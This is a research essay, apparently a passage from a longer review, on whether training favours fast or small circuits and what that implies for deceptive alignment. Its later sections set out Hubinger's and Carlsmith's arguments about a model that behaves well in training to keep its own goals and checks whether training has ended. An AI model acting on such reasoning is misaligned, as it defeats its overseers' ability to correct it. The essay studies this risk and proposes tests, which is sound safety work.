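In modular addition, running time could not have favoured either the memorising or the trigonometric circuit, because an ordinary network takes the same time to run whichever circuit it uses. A forward pass, one run through the layers from input to output, multiplies every weight by its input, whatever the weight's value. A language model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications per token whether the text is a nursery rhyme or a proof, and it would do just as many if nine tenths of its weights were zero.

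Adding the number of operations to the loss would not change this. A developer could train on L(w) + τC(w), where C(w) is the number of operations in a pass and τ sets the penalty per operation. But C(w) is the same for every w, so its gradient is zero and every training step would be the same as before. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and Jacot's theorem relates one kind of weight norm to circuit size, but any saving in operations is a by-product of small weights.

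Training could still indirectly favor solutions that take less computation to run. A method with too many serial steps does not fit in the network, and a circuit that uses fewer units leaves more for other circuits. Random disturbances during training might also break long chains of steps more often than short ones.

### A ceiling on serial depth

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before producing a token. *Ceiling of a Task* cites Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) for the exact limit. If the number of layers is fixed and the arithmetic has limited precision, a Boolean circuit with majority gates, constant depth and polynomial size can compute anything that one forward pass can.

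This limit rules out solutions that are too slow, but it does not favor faster ones among those that fit. In a 32-layer network, a method that needs 30 layers can have exactly the same loss as one that needs three. The limit would matter much more if good solutions were so rare that most only just fit than if many were well below it.

The best-known evidence that transformers learn methods of low depth comes from automata. An automaton has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another with each symbol it reads, like the three-state loop for divisibility by 3. Running it directly on T symbols takes T serial steps. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can always do the same job with a number of layers proportional to log T, by combining moves instead of tracking the state.

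In the divisibility loop, reading a 1 sends the remainders 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 0 and 2, and reading a 0 sends them to 0, 2 and 1. Reading 1 and then 0 therefore sends them to 2, 0 and 1. The network can compute this combined mapping without knowing the starting remainder, so it can combine all the pairs of adjacent digits at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Many automata need even fewer layers. Parity needs only one, in which attention counts the 1s and the units after it compute whether the count is odd.

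Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols labeled with the correct state at every position. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs with enough layers was over 99% accurate on new sequences. Training was unstable, and in some runs accuracy later fell.

So gradient descent can find methods of low serial depth. But these transformers couldn't have used the slow method, because a 16-layer network can't run 100 steps in sequence at one step per layer. The shortcuts also don't save operations. To give the state at all 100 positions, the pairwise scheme combines moves 573 times, and each combination has to cover every possible state. The loop takes 100 steps, each covering only one state.

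The extra width that a shallow network needs can be much larger. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that combine a sequence of elements, for example by adding numbers modulo 10. To add ten numbers this way, their two-layer construction needs 28,160 hidden units, while their recurrent one needs 30 and uses them nine times. They proved that the width of a two-layer network must grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. A deeper network can combine neighbouring elements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. But they did not show that gradient descent finds this solution, and they have only partial evidence that it finds the recurrent one.

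*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* describes a case where transformers had more than one method available. A constant-depth method exists for permutations of three objects, but the researchers looked for signs of it and found none. Their models used grouping schemes whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so training did not settle on the lowest available depth. Which scheme a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the purely associative method, while the same models trained from random weights tended to learn the one that begins with parity. Training on parity labels first pushed models towards the parity method. These results point to learnability as the reason models learned one method over another.

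The data format also affects which method a network learns. Liu and colleagues found that their parity networks failed on sequences with an unusual number of 1s, which is consistent with the networks having learned to count and never having seen such a count. When they trained transformers to write out each state and attend mostly to recent tokens, the transformers instead learned the step-by-step method, which kept working on longer sequences.

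Testing for a preference requires a network that can implement both methods. A 16-layer transformer can process a 12-symbol sequence with the loop, at one step per layer, or with the pairwise scheme, which needs only about four layers. An experimenter could write the loop into the weights by hand, continue training, and see whether the network switches to the pairwise scheme. If it switched even when the two solutions had equal loss and equal weight norm, that would be evidence of a preference for low depth. If it kept the loop, but found the pairwise scheme when trained from random weights, learnability would be enough to explain the shortcuts.

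### Are layers scarce?

A smaller circuit could lower the loss by leaving units and layers free for other circuits. This reward would be delayed, because a free unit doesn't lower the loss until another circuit starts using it. The reward would also be small if the network already had units and layers to spare.

Large language models seem to have more layers than they need. Each layer adds its output to a list of numbers called the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, although it did affect the prediction of the current token. The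 second half therefore seems mostly to adjust the probabilities of the next token rather than compute intermediate results for later use.

Harder maths problems and questions that needed more reasoning steps did not shift the computation to later layers. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to each layer of a separately trained 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model apparently spread a similar computation over more layers. If training favoured short chains, the larger model should have done that computation in the first few dozen layers and left the rest idle.

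Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to more models and located the point where layers stop erasing features from the residual stream and begin to strengthen them. On school maths problems, this was layer 16 of 28 in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and layer 46 of 64 in a 32-billion-parameter one. It came at about the same relative depth on easy questions and competition problems, and training on long written reasoning did not move it later. But the measures are rough. By one measure, a small model's turning point was layer 1 on school maths but layers 20 and 24 on an easier and a harder test.

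Results from other methods are less uniform. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked how models answer multiple-choice questions and found that early layers rank the valid options highest, while later layers choose between them. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing middle and deep layers seriously harmed reasoning but harmed fact retrieval much less. The later layers are therefore useful, even if they seldom build long chains. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) estimates that the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly proportional to 1/depth, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves it.

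Models more likely make light use of later layers because the standard architecture makes those layers hard to use than because training rewards saving computation. The residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a late layer needs larger weights to change it by the same proportion, and Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages large weights. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a correction for this "curse of depth" that divides the normalised input of layer l by √l. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), a common design stopped improving beyond 256 layers, while a modified one kept improving up to 512. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found weak late layers in protein models too, so the pattern is not limited to language.

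The training task also matters. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. The effect was stronger when the models had to predict only the answers, not the wording of the questions.

None of these studies varied how much competition there was for the network's capacity, which the argument from scarcity depends on. One could train networks of a fixed size on a target task alongside zero, ten or a hundred unrelated tasks, without weight decay, and measure the smallest circuit that performs the target task. If that circuit shrank as tasks were added, competition for capacity would be rewarding small circuits. Repeating the runs in a much wider network would show whether the extra tasks had an effect of their own, for example by producing components that the target circuit could reuse.

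### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a good place to check whether training favours circuits with few operations, because compact methods for it exist. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found something other than a compact method in four pretrained language models. In Llama3-8B, which reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, about 200 units in each of 16 middle and late layers were enough for most of the model's performance on a given arithmetic operation.

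Each of these units follows a rule of thumb. For the problem 226 − 68, one active unit responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. No single rule picks out the answer, 158, but many of them raise its score. Switching off all the units for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it much less on other problems.

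Nikankin and colleagues also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. At step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, these rules already accounted for most of its correct answers. They found no earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced, so this was not a case of grokking.

Not everyone describes the mechanism this way. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts the research into two camps and places Kantamneni and Tegmark in the other one. They argue that mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. *Close enough?* (2026) cites Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. These accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to a remainder could be detecting a position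 on a circle, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists remainder rules among the main types of heuristic.

The models do far more computation than addition requires. The 3,200 units in Llama3-8B are far fewer than the roughly half a million entries in a table of all sums up to 1,000, but Ganesan's hand-coded adder handles ten-digit numbers with five parameters. The comparison is loose because the adder's input format suited the task and a language model's does not, but the gap is very wide. The rules have low serial depth because they run in parallel, and each lowers the loss on its own. The low-hanging fruit account predicts this without assuming that training favors solutions that take little compute to run.

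An experiment could separate the two explanations by building a compact adder into a language model and then training the model further on ordinary text. If the adder survived and few rules of thumb formed around it, the rules in normal models would be there because they are easy to find. If rules of thumb displaced the working adder, something other than ease of discovery would have to favour them, possibly their low serial depth. Repeating the experiment with an adder that needs more layers could test that possibility.

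### Circuits under enforced sparsity

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much circuits shrink when training forces them to be small. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as many units as possible while keeping the task loss below a target, and counted the remaining connections.

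Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same loss on code. One sparse model used nine connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

Enforcing sparsity produced much smaller circuits, so ordinary training does not keep circuits as small as it could. The factor of 16 may overstate the difference in size, because each remaining unit in a dense model is connected to many others. The number of connections can then grow with the square of the number of units, so 16 times the connections might mean only four times the units. That would still be well above the smallest size that works.

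The smaller circuits did not reduce the computation needed to run the models. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Scattered zeros save little computation on current hardware, and a network with so few connections per unit has to be much wider. Sparsity does make the models easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, which is not true of dense models.

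Some of the compact circuits are also only approximately right. To determine whether a list in the code is nested, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text instead of counting them. In a long list the average becomes too small, and the model closes the list with too few brackets. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so those models probably use a similar shallow method, even though they were not forced to be sparse.

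The natural follow-up is to remove the sparsity constraint and continue training the model with all its weights free to change. If its circuits stayed compact, then small circuits would be stable under ordinary training and merely hard to find. If they spread out again while the loss on each task stayed the same, ordinary training would not favor small circuits. Repeating the run without weight decay would show how much of the result was due to the weight norm.

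### Noise and dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Suppose it removes each unit with a probability of 10%, and a method needs a chain of ten units. The chain stays intact in 0.9^10, or about 35%, of training steps, while a chain of two stays intact in 81%. Long chains should therefore raise the training loss more often, which would push gradient descent toward shorter ones.

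It could also protect them with redundancy. With three copies of every unit in the chain of ten, a step fails only if all three copies are missing, and the chain survives 99% of the time but uses three times as many operations. The error-correcting program in the argument about learning coefficients also used extra operations to tolerate errors. Noise may thus favour short chains, wide redundant ones, or both, but only the short chains would need less computation to run.

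LayerDrop applies dropout to whole layers. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) describes it as training a network so that it can run at any depth. Because later layers may be missing, this training rewards reaching a usable answer early. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether dropout shortens the circuits that networks learn. One could test this by training the same architecture at several dropout rates on a task with a known long method and a known short one, then counting the serial steps and duplicated units in each trained network.

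### Paying for iterations

When a network controls how long it runs, the loss can depend on how much computation it uses. Graves proposed an early scheme, adaptive computation time, in 2016. It adds a unit to a recurrent network that outputs a probability of stopping after each step. The network stops when these probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the loss includes a "ponder cost" for the steps taken. PonderNet (2021) instead pulls the distribution of stopping times towards a fixed one in which early stops are more likely, as *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) describes.

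Looped language models, which reuse one block of layers, have revived the approach. They could in principle run two iterations on an easy token and eight on a hard one. Wu and colleagues at Apple trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and a maximum of eight iterations, and checked how many iterations the models actually ran.

| Training loss, 370 million parameters | Average iterations predicted | Average iterations run | Iterations run for a batch of 32 texts |
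|---|---|---|---|
| scores a mixture of all iterations | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| scores each iteration separately | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

In the first row, training lowered the predicted number of iterations but barely lowered the actual number. A token's stopping probabilities can give an average of 3.7 iterations and still put 18% on the eighth. If the token stops only when their running total reaches 90%, it runs all eight. The loss penalized the probabilities but didn't depend on when the token actually stopped. It also scored only a weighted mixture of the network's states after each iteration, so no single early state had to be good enough to use.

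Scoring every iteration separately fixed this, but only with a strong penalty for stopping late. Even then, most of the gain was lost because a batch of texts has to wait for its slowest token. The potential gain was also small. Among the smallest models, one that always ran three iterations was only about 0.02 bits per byte of text worse than one that always ran eight, while the gap between the smallest and largest models was 0.24.

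Ouro, a released looped model, has a more successful stopping rule. After each loop, a gate estimates whether to stop, and a later stage of training refines the gate using how much an extra loop lowers the loss. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* reports that this gate did better than the alternatives at every budget on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A much simpler rule, which stops when the internal state is barely changing, came within one or two points of it. Wu and colleagues found that batching removes most of Ouro's saving too.

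*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the probabilities from this kind of gate both decide when to stop and set how much each loop counts in the training loss. A penalty on late stopping therefore also changes what the loops learn, and the two effects are hard to separate. Cutting a model off early can also give misleading results. In *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), part of the apparent harm came from poorly calibrated outputs at depths the model had not trained at. Another 1,000 training steps with randomly varied depth reduced that part from 29.9% of the harm to 5.1%.

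### Paying for tokens

Models that write out their reasoning can also vary how much computation they use, because every token takes another forward pass. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 1,000, so there is no incentive to be brief apart from any limit on total length.

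When training doesn't penalize length, outputs can get longer for no benefit. *ATLAS* (2026) trained a model to reason about images, once with a length penalty and once without. Without the penalty, outputs were 43.8% longer and no more accurate.

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested the reward

R = 1[correct] − λ × (number of tokens),

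where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ was 0.005. The model was Llama-3.2-1B and the test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last two columns of the table work out the average reward from the measured accuracy and length, first at the λ used in training and then at a λ one fifth as large.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reward at λ = 0.005 | Reward at λ = 0.001 |
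|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 | 0.461 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 | 0.368 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 | 0.327 |

After 50 training steps, the model wrote 63% fewer tokens and lost a third of its accuracy, but its score on the stated objective rose. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, cutting 49 tokens adds 0.245 to the score, more than the 0.183 lost in accuracy. With a penalty below about 0.0037, the original behaviour would have scored higher. This is clear evidence that training can lower execution cost when the objective includes it, and that the size of the penalty determines how much accuracy the model loses in return.

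Larger models show a similar trade-off between length and accuracy. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning with a length penalty. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, its answers shrank from 6,595 to 5,599 tokens and its accuracy fell from 60% to 51%. Steering the original model towards short answers as it wrote, without retraining it, gave answers of nearly the same length with 54% accuracy.

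Penalizing length does not always reduce accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer cut the average from 9,988 to 5,146 tokens and slightly raised accuracy. The paper's own method, which also rewards useful steps and adapts the penalty to each step, cut the average to 4,367 tokens. A fixed penalty on every step gave even shorter answers but did badly on hard problems. Much of the original text was evidently unnecessary, but it is hard to remove without also removing steps that the answer depends on.

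Several methods from 2025 vary the penalty for long answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the Adaptive Length Penalty estimates how hard a question is from the share of sampled answers that are right, and penalizes each token more on easy questions. ShorterBetter uses the shortest correct answer in a group of samples as its target length. *APR* (2026) objects that such methods still treat an answer as a whole and can cut necessary steps. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, which gradually lowers the maximum number of tokens during training instead of penalizing each token.

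Some problems require a minimum number of serial tokens. *Let Me Think!* (2025) considers questions about which points in a graph are connected. Under an assumption from complexity theory, one chain of reasoning of polynomial length can answer them, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing. A heavy enough length penalty would rule out the long chain and leave only guesses and partial shortcuts.

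A token penalty also doesn't penalize computation inside each forward pass. Training with one could therefore shorten the text by removing padding, by removing necessary steps, or by moving steps into the layers. Huang and colleagues and Tsilivis and colleagues deliberately moved steps into the layers with parity and running totals. To find out which happens, one could train a model with a length penalty on problems with known intermediate results, then test whether a simple readout of its internal state can recover the results it no longer writes. If it can, and replacing those results inside the network changes the answer, the model still computes them without writing them out.

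## What does the distinction change in the debate over deceptive models?

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training to keep its own goals. Training tends to change goals that lead to bad results, so the model would do what training rewards for now and pursue its own goals later.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Only the first two rounds are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, training changes its goal to A. The agent therefore reaches B three times if it goes to A in both training rounds and then to B, but only once if it goes to B immediately. Going to A during training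 works as a strategy only if the agent knows these rules and has a goal that extends beyond the current round.

During training, this agent behaves exactly like one that really aims for A, so both have the same loss. Which agent emerges depends on the inductive bias of training, and most of the debate is about whether that bias favours simple models or fast ones.

### A shorter goal and a longer calculation

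Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assumes training is so demanding that every successful model must understand exactly what is being rewarded. He then compares models that have the same knowledge of the world and the same planning procedure but different goals. An aligned model needs the intended goal, which may take many bits to specify. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out from its general knowledge what training rewards. A bias towards short descriptions therefore favours the deceptive model, and the advantage grows with the complexity of the intended goal.

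The deceptive model needs extra computation on each input to infer that doing well in training serves its own goal and to check whether training is still going on. The aligned model skips both steps, so a bias towards fast models counts against deception.

Neither the simplicity bias nor the speed bias is as well established as the argument needs. Hubinger calls an algorithm simple if it would make a short program when rewritten as ordinary code. Small networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, but that doesn't show that gradient descent finds short programs, and it failed to find one even when Shaw and colleagues rewarded short descriptions directly. An ordinary forward pass takes the same amount of computation whichever goal the network has, so a deceptive model's extra reasoning can count against it only indirectly.

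### How much would each cost matter?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls these models schemers and separates two ways in which a model's complexity or computation could affect what training selects. In the "contributors to reward" frame, a complex goal or a long calculation matters only because it uses parameters or computing steps that could have earned more reward. In the "extra criteria" frame, the optimizer favours simple or fast models even when they earn no more reward. Carlsmith compares predicting what training selects to predicting which house someone will buy when we know that they care a great deal about price and suspect that they have other, poorly understood preferences, and he would start with the price. Hubinger replied that the two frames are dual views of the same question.

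Only the reward frame offers a clear mechanism by which extra reasoning inside a fixed network could matter. Simplicity could matter in both frames because of the bias in random weights.

*Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of Carlsmith's report, estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. The real saving is probably smaller, because a deceptive model also has to understand honesty to imitate it, so it saves only on connecting the concept to its behaviour. Even if the model had 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits would be enough to pick one out.

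Carlsmith then estimates how much computation the extra reasoning takes. If a network with 1,000 layers can run at most 10,000 serial steps per input, and deciding to play along takes ten steps, the decision uses at least 0.1% of those available. That is a thousand times the share of parameters that a simpler goal saves, so he guesses that the speed disadvantage is larger than the simplicity advantage.

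He calls this calculation hazy, and gives several reasons why the extra reasoning might take little time or computation. The network could do it in parallel with the task, or remember the conclusion instead of deriving it again for each input. A capable model may also need little reasoning to reach the conclusion. But if the extra reasoning needs its own parameters, they offset some of what the simpler goal saves.

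A percentage of parameters and a percentage of steps are also hard to compare without knowing how much each adds to reward. Large language models make light use of their later layers, which suggests that a few serial steps add very little. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* estimates that the part of the loss due to limited depth is proportional to 1/depth. If so, giving up one layer in 1,000 would raise that part by about 0.1%. Carlsmith accepts that differences this small could disappear in the noise of training.

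Another argument for deception relies on counting goals. Many long-term goals would lead a model to pretend to be aligned during training, while few goals are aligned, so a model chosen at random from those that succeed in training would probably be deceptive. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) rejects this reasoning. Carlsmith gives it some weight but points out that training does not choose at random. If deceptive goals outnumbered the others by 2^100 to 1, and each training step could halve the set of candidates, 100 steps would cancel the advantage. If training does resemble random sampling, the argument should compare the weight-space volume of the goals, not their number, because a thousand goals could together occupy less volume than one goal that many settings of the weights produce.

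### Combining speed with simplicity

Some alignment researchers hope that a bias towards both speed and simplicity would rule out deception. They compare an aligned program with two deceptive ones. The first deceptive program stores a short goal of its own and works out the intended goal on every input, so it is shorter than the aligned program but slower. The second saves time by storing the intended goal as well, but it is still longer and slower than the aligned program because it also has a second goal and a check for the end of training. Only the first can compete with the aligned program, and a large enough penalty on running time would exclude it. In practice, a developer could start with a model that runs for only a few iterations and increase the number until it performs well enough.

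In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger replies that nobody knows how much weight to give running time relative to program length. Carlsmith's figures show how much the result depends on that weight. Suppose the deceptive program is 50 bits shorter but needs ten steps more than the aligned program's 10,000. Levin's measure Kt adds one bit for each doubling of the running time, so the ten extra steps add about 0.0014 bits and the deceptive program wins easily. The stricter measure KT adds one bit per step, and the deceptive program still wins by 40 bits. A penalty of more than five bits per step would reverse the result, but none of the formal speed priors penalizes time that heavily.

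Memory weakens the penalty further. If the model can store its conclusions from one input to the next, it only has to do the reasoning once and can look up the result afterwards.

A penalty on computation time can also encourage wrong goals that involve no deception. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can avoid the injury without that reasoning. Similarly, a model trained with a time penalty may learn goals that are easy to act on and usually agree with the intended one.

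If the penalty on time is very strong, the winning program is likely to be a lookup table of the training examples, which has no answer for any other input. In Hubinger's physics example, most of the balls in a simulated box collide only with their neighbours during training, so a fast program saves time by never checking other pairs, and it fails once the balls mix. He thinks the best solution is to penalise the number of logic gates, because each stored entry then adds to the penalty. But he doesn't know whether this balance between length and time would favour aligned models.

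Hubinger also argues that fast models generalise badly. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks that could fit the training data perfectly did worst on new examples. One commenter objected that the experiment varied the width of the networks, which hardly affects how long they take to run in parallel. Hubinger notes that networks with very different ratios of depth to width perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth might do little harm. Learnability is also a problem, because the networks in the experiment were the smallest that gradient descent managed to fit and, as with multiplication, smaller ones might be able to do the task. The translation result is therefore little evidence of how the solutions that take the least computation to run would generalise.

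Another option is to penalise average running time instead of the maximum. Hubinger suggests that written reasoning could have this effect, because a model would use the shortest chain of thought that solves each problem. A model would do this only if training penalises length. He expects such a penalty to discourage deception on easy inputs but not on hard ones, where the model needs a long calculation anyway.

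A prior over training traces penalises circuit gates whose output never changes during training. A deceptive model's check for the end of training would output "no" every time, so this prior would favour replacing it with a constant. A penalty on circuit depth might not remove the check, because in a circuit of depth 10, a side calculation of depth 9 can run alongside the main one without adding any delay. However, the trace prior also penalises useful parts that training never happened to exercise, such as the collision check for distant balls. It is also an idea about Boolean circuits that nobody seems to have tested on trained networks.

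### Searching inside a model

Even a perfect preference for fast models might not prevent deception, because a fast model could contain a slow one. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) considers a family of tasks such as "classify this image, given these training examples". With enough different tasks, the quickest way to handle them all may be to run a learning procedure inside the model that finds a suitable program for each task and runs it. A penalty on the outer model's running time makes it search quickly, but a quick search returns the programs that are easiest to find, which are not necessarily the fastest to run.

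Suppose the inner search works like Levin's and takes about 2^ℓ × T steps to find a program of ℓ bits that runs for T steps. It would take about 10^12 steps to find a 20-bit program that runs for a million steps, and about 10^21 to find a 60-bit program that runs for a thousand. The search finds the 20-bit program about a billion times sooner and returns it, even though it takes a thousand times longer to run. If short programs tend to be deceptive, the outer preference for speed has still led to a deceptive program.

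One commenter doubted that the fastest model would search at all, since it could save time by storing the results. Hubinger answered that a table of results grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For example, a general method for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function should eventually take fewer gates than a list of answers for every such function. The commenter still expected a good set of rules of thumb to be faster than a general search.

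The formal proof adds less than its title suggests. Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other behaviour. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a family of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task also has a deceptive smallest circuit. The existence of such a family is still an assumption. The informal argument is stronger because it needs only that solutions that are easy to find differ from those that are quick to run, and trained networks clearly show this difference.

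### Which parts does training build first?

Arguments about speed and simplicity are comparisons of finished models, but gradient descent must reach those models through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues made this point in 2019, calling a learned algorithm "reachable" if a path of steadily improving models leads to it.

Deception requires a goal that extends beyond the current task, knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that training will eventually stop changing the model. If each part were useless without the others, deception would be as hard to learn as parity, where finding some of the relevant bits doesn't lower the loss. But knowledge of the training process is useful without the other two parts, for example when a model predicts text about machine learning or plans its own actions. A model can therefore learn that part separately, which leaves fewer parts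 to learn at once, as in a staircase function.

In Hubinger's account, a model begins with rough goals that worked early in training. For example, an agent that always finds a coin at the right edge of the screen might learn to go right. Refining such goals soon stops helping much, while learning about the world continues to help. Before long, the model has learned more about what training rewards than its goals reflect.

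Training could close this gap by making the model act directly on that knowledge, but then it has to specify exactly what the model should follow. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but not if a human raised it. Hubinger thinks it is easier to extend the existing rough goal into the future. The model's own planning would then lead it to do whatever training rewards. The effect of that change depends on what the model has already learned:

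| What the model has already learned | Effect of making its goal long-term |
|---|---|
| a rough goal, but nothing about its training | lowers reward whenever the long-term goal conflicts with the task |
| a rough goal and how its training works | raises reward, because the model now plays along |
| an accurate goal and how its training works | no gain, so training has no reason to make the change |

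Carlsmith makes the point in the first row, and the other two rows follow from Hubinger's account. Carlsmith also asks whether gradient descent could make the change through small adjustments that each increase the reward, but nobody has shown that it could.

Hubinger also assumes that a model has a distinct goal that training can change without changing anything else. The arithmetic circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found consist of many separate rules of thumb, as the low-hanging fruit account predicts. If goals form the same way, there may be no single goal to extend. In a related argument, Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for a payment at the end. Carlsmith expects the enthusiast to do better because of many small habits and tastes that suit the work. He gives the argument little weight for AI,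 but such habits would be easy for gradient descent to learn, since each one helps on its own.

Language models usually learn about the world first, by predicting text, and only later learn how developers want them to behave. Hubinger thinks this order makes deception more likely if the intended behaviour is complex. He considers predicting text less risky in itself because that goal is simple. But early training also gives the model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. Later training only has to connect those concepts to behaviour, which could also make an aligned model easier to reach.

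How much the order matters depends on path dependence, the degree to which early events in a training run determine its outcome. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence, in which different runs converge on the same solution. He supports this with grokking and the finding by Mingard and colleagues that gradient descent reaches a given function about as often as random sampling does. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that sometimes generalised in completely different ways after the same further training.

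Grokking is weaker evidence than he suggests. Networks that master modular addition can end up with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and Varma and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for generalisation depends on where training starts. The sampling comparisons used small tasks. Carlsmith adds that if only simplicity mattered, training with gold coins might produce a model whose goal is to maximise hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He doubts this, which implies that he thinks the path training takes has some influence on the result.

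### What would each side need to show?

Estimates of the risk differ widely. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals, understands its situation and has gone through standard training. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that deception depends on four separate properties, including goal-directed behaviour. In *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* (2024), the sceptic estimates 0.1% to 1% and the advocate 40%. These estimates rest mostly on arguments, which depend on different claims about training that experiments could test separately.

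People who expect simplicity to favour deception would need to show that a deceptive goal is more efficient than an aligned one in a way that affects training. They could build each goal into a separate copy of the same small model and compare the weight norms the copies need for the same performance. They would also have to show that training from an ordinary starting point reaches the more efficient version, since gradient descent often misses efficient solutions.

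Anyone relying on a speed bias to prevent deceptive models would need evidence that a few extra serial steps reduce reward in a network of realistic depth. One test would be to train networks of different depths on a task that a model can do either for its own sake or as a means to a later goal. If shallower networks learned the later goal less often, even though they could all still do the task, the extra reasoning would matter. If the share that learned the later goal were the same at every depth, a speed bias of this size would offer little protection.

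Researchers could test whether the order of learning matters by giving several models the same training data but teaching them about their own training at different points. If the models' final goals depended on the timing, the path of training would matter more than either prior. Otherwise, comparing finished models would be the right approach.

Whether a deceptive goal would last also matters. Hubinger argues that once a model pretends to have the intended goal, its real goal no longer affects its performance, so only regularisation such as weight decay still acts on that goal. In a model trained on modular addition, weight decay eventually removed a memorising circuit that fitted every training example. Carlsmith suggests that training could similarly keep a stored conclusion such as "do well in training" and discard the goal that first led to it. Researchers could test this by building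 a deceptive goal into a small model and continuing to train it with and without weight decay.
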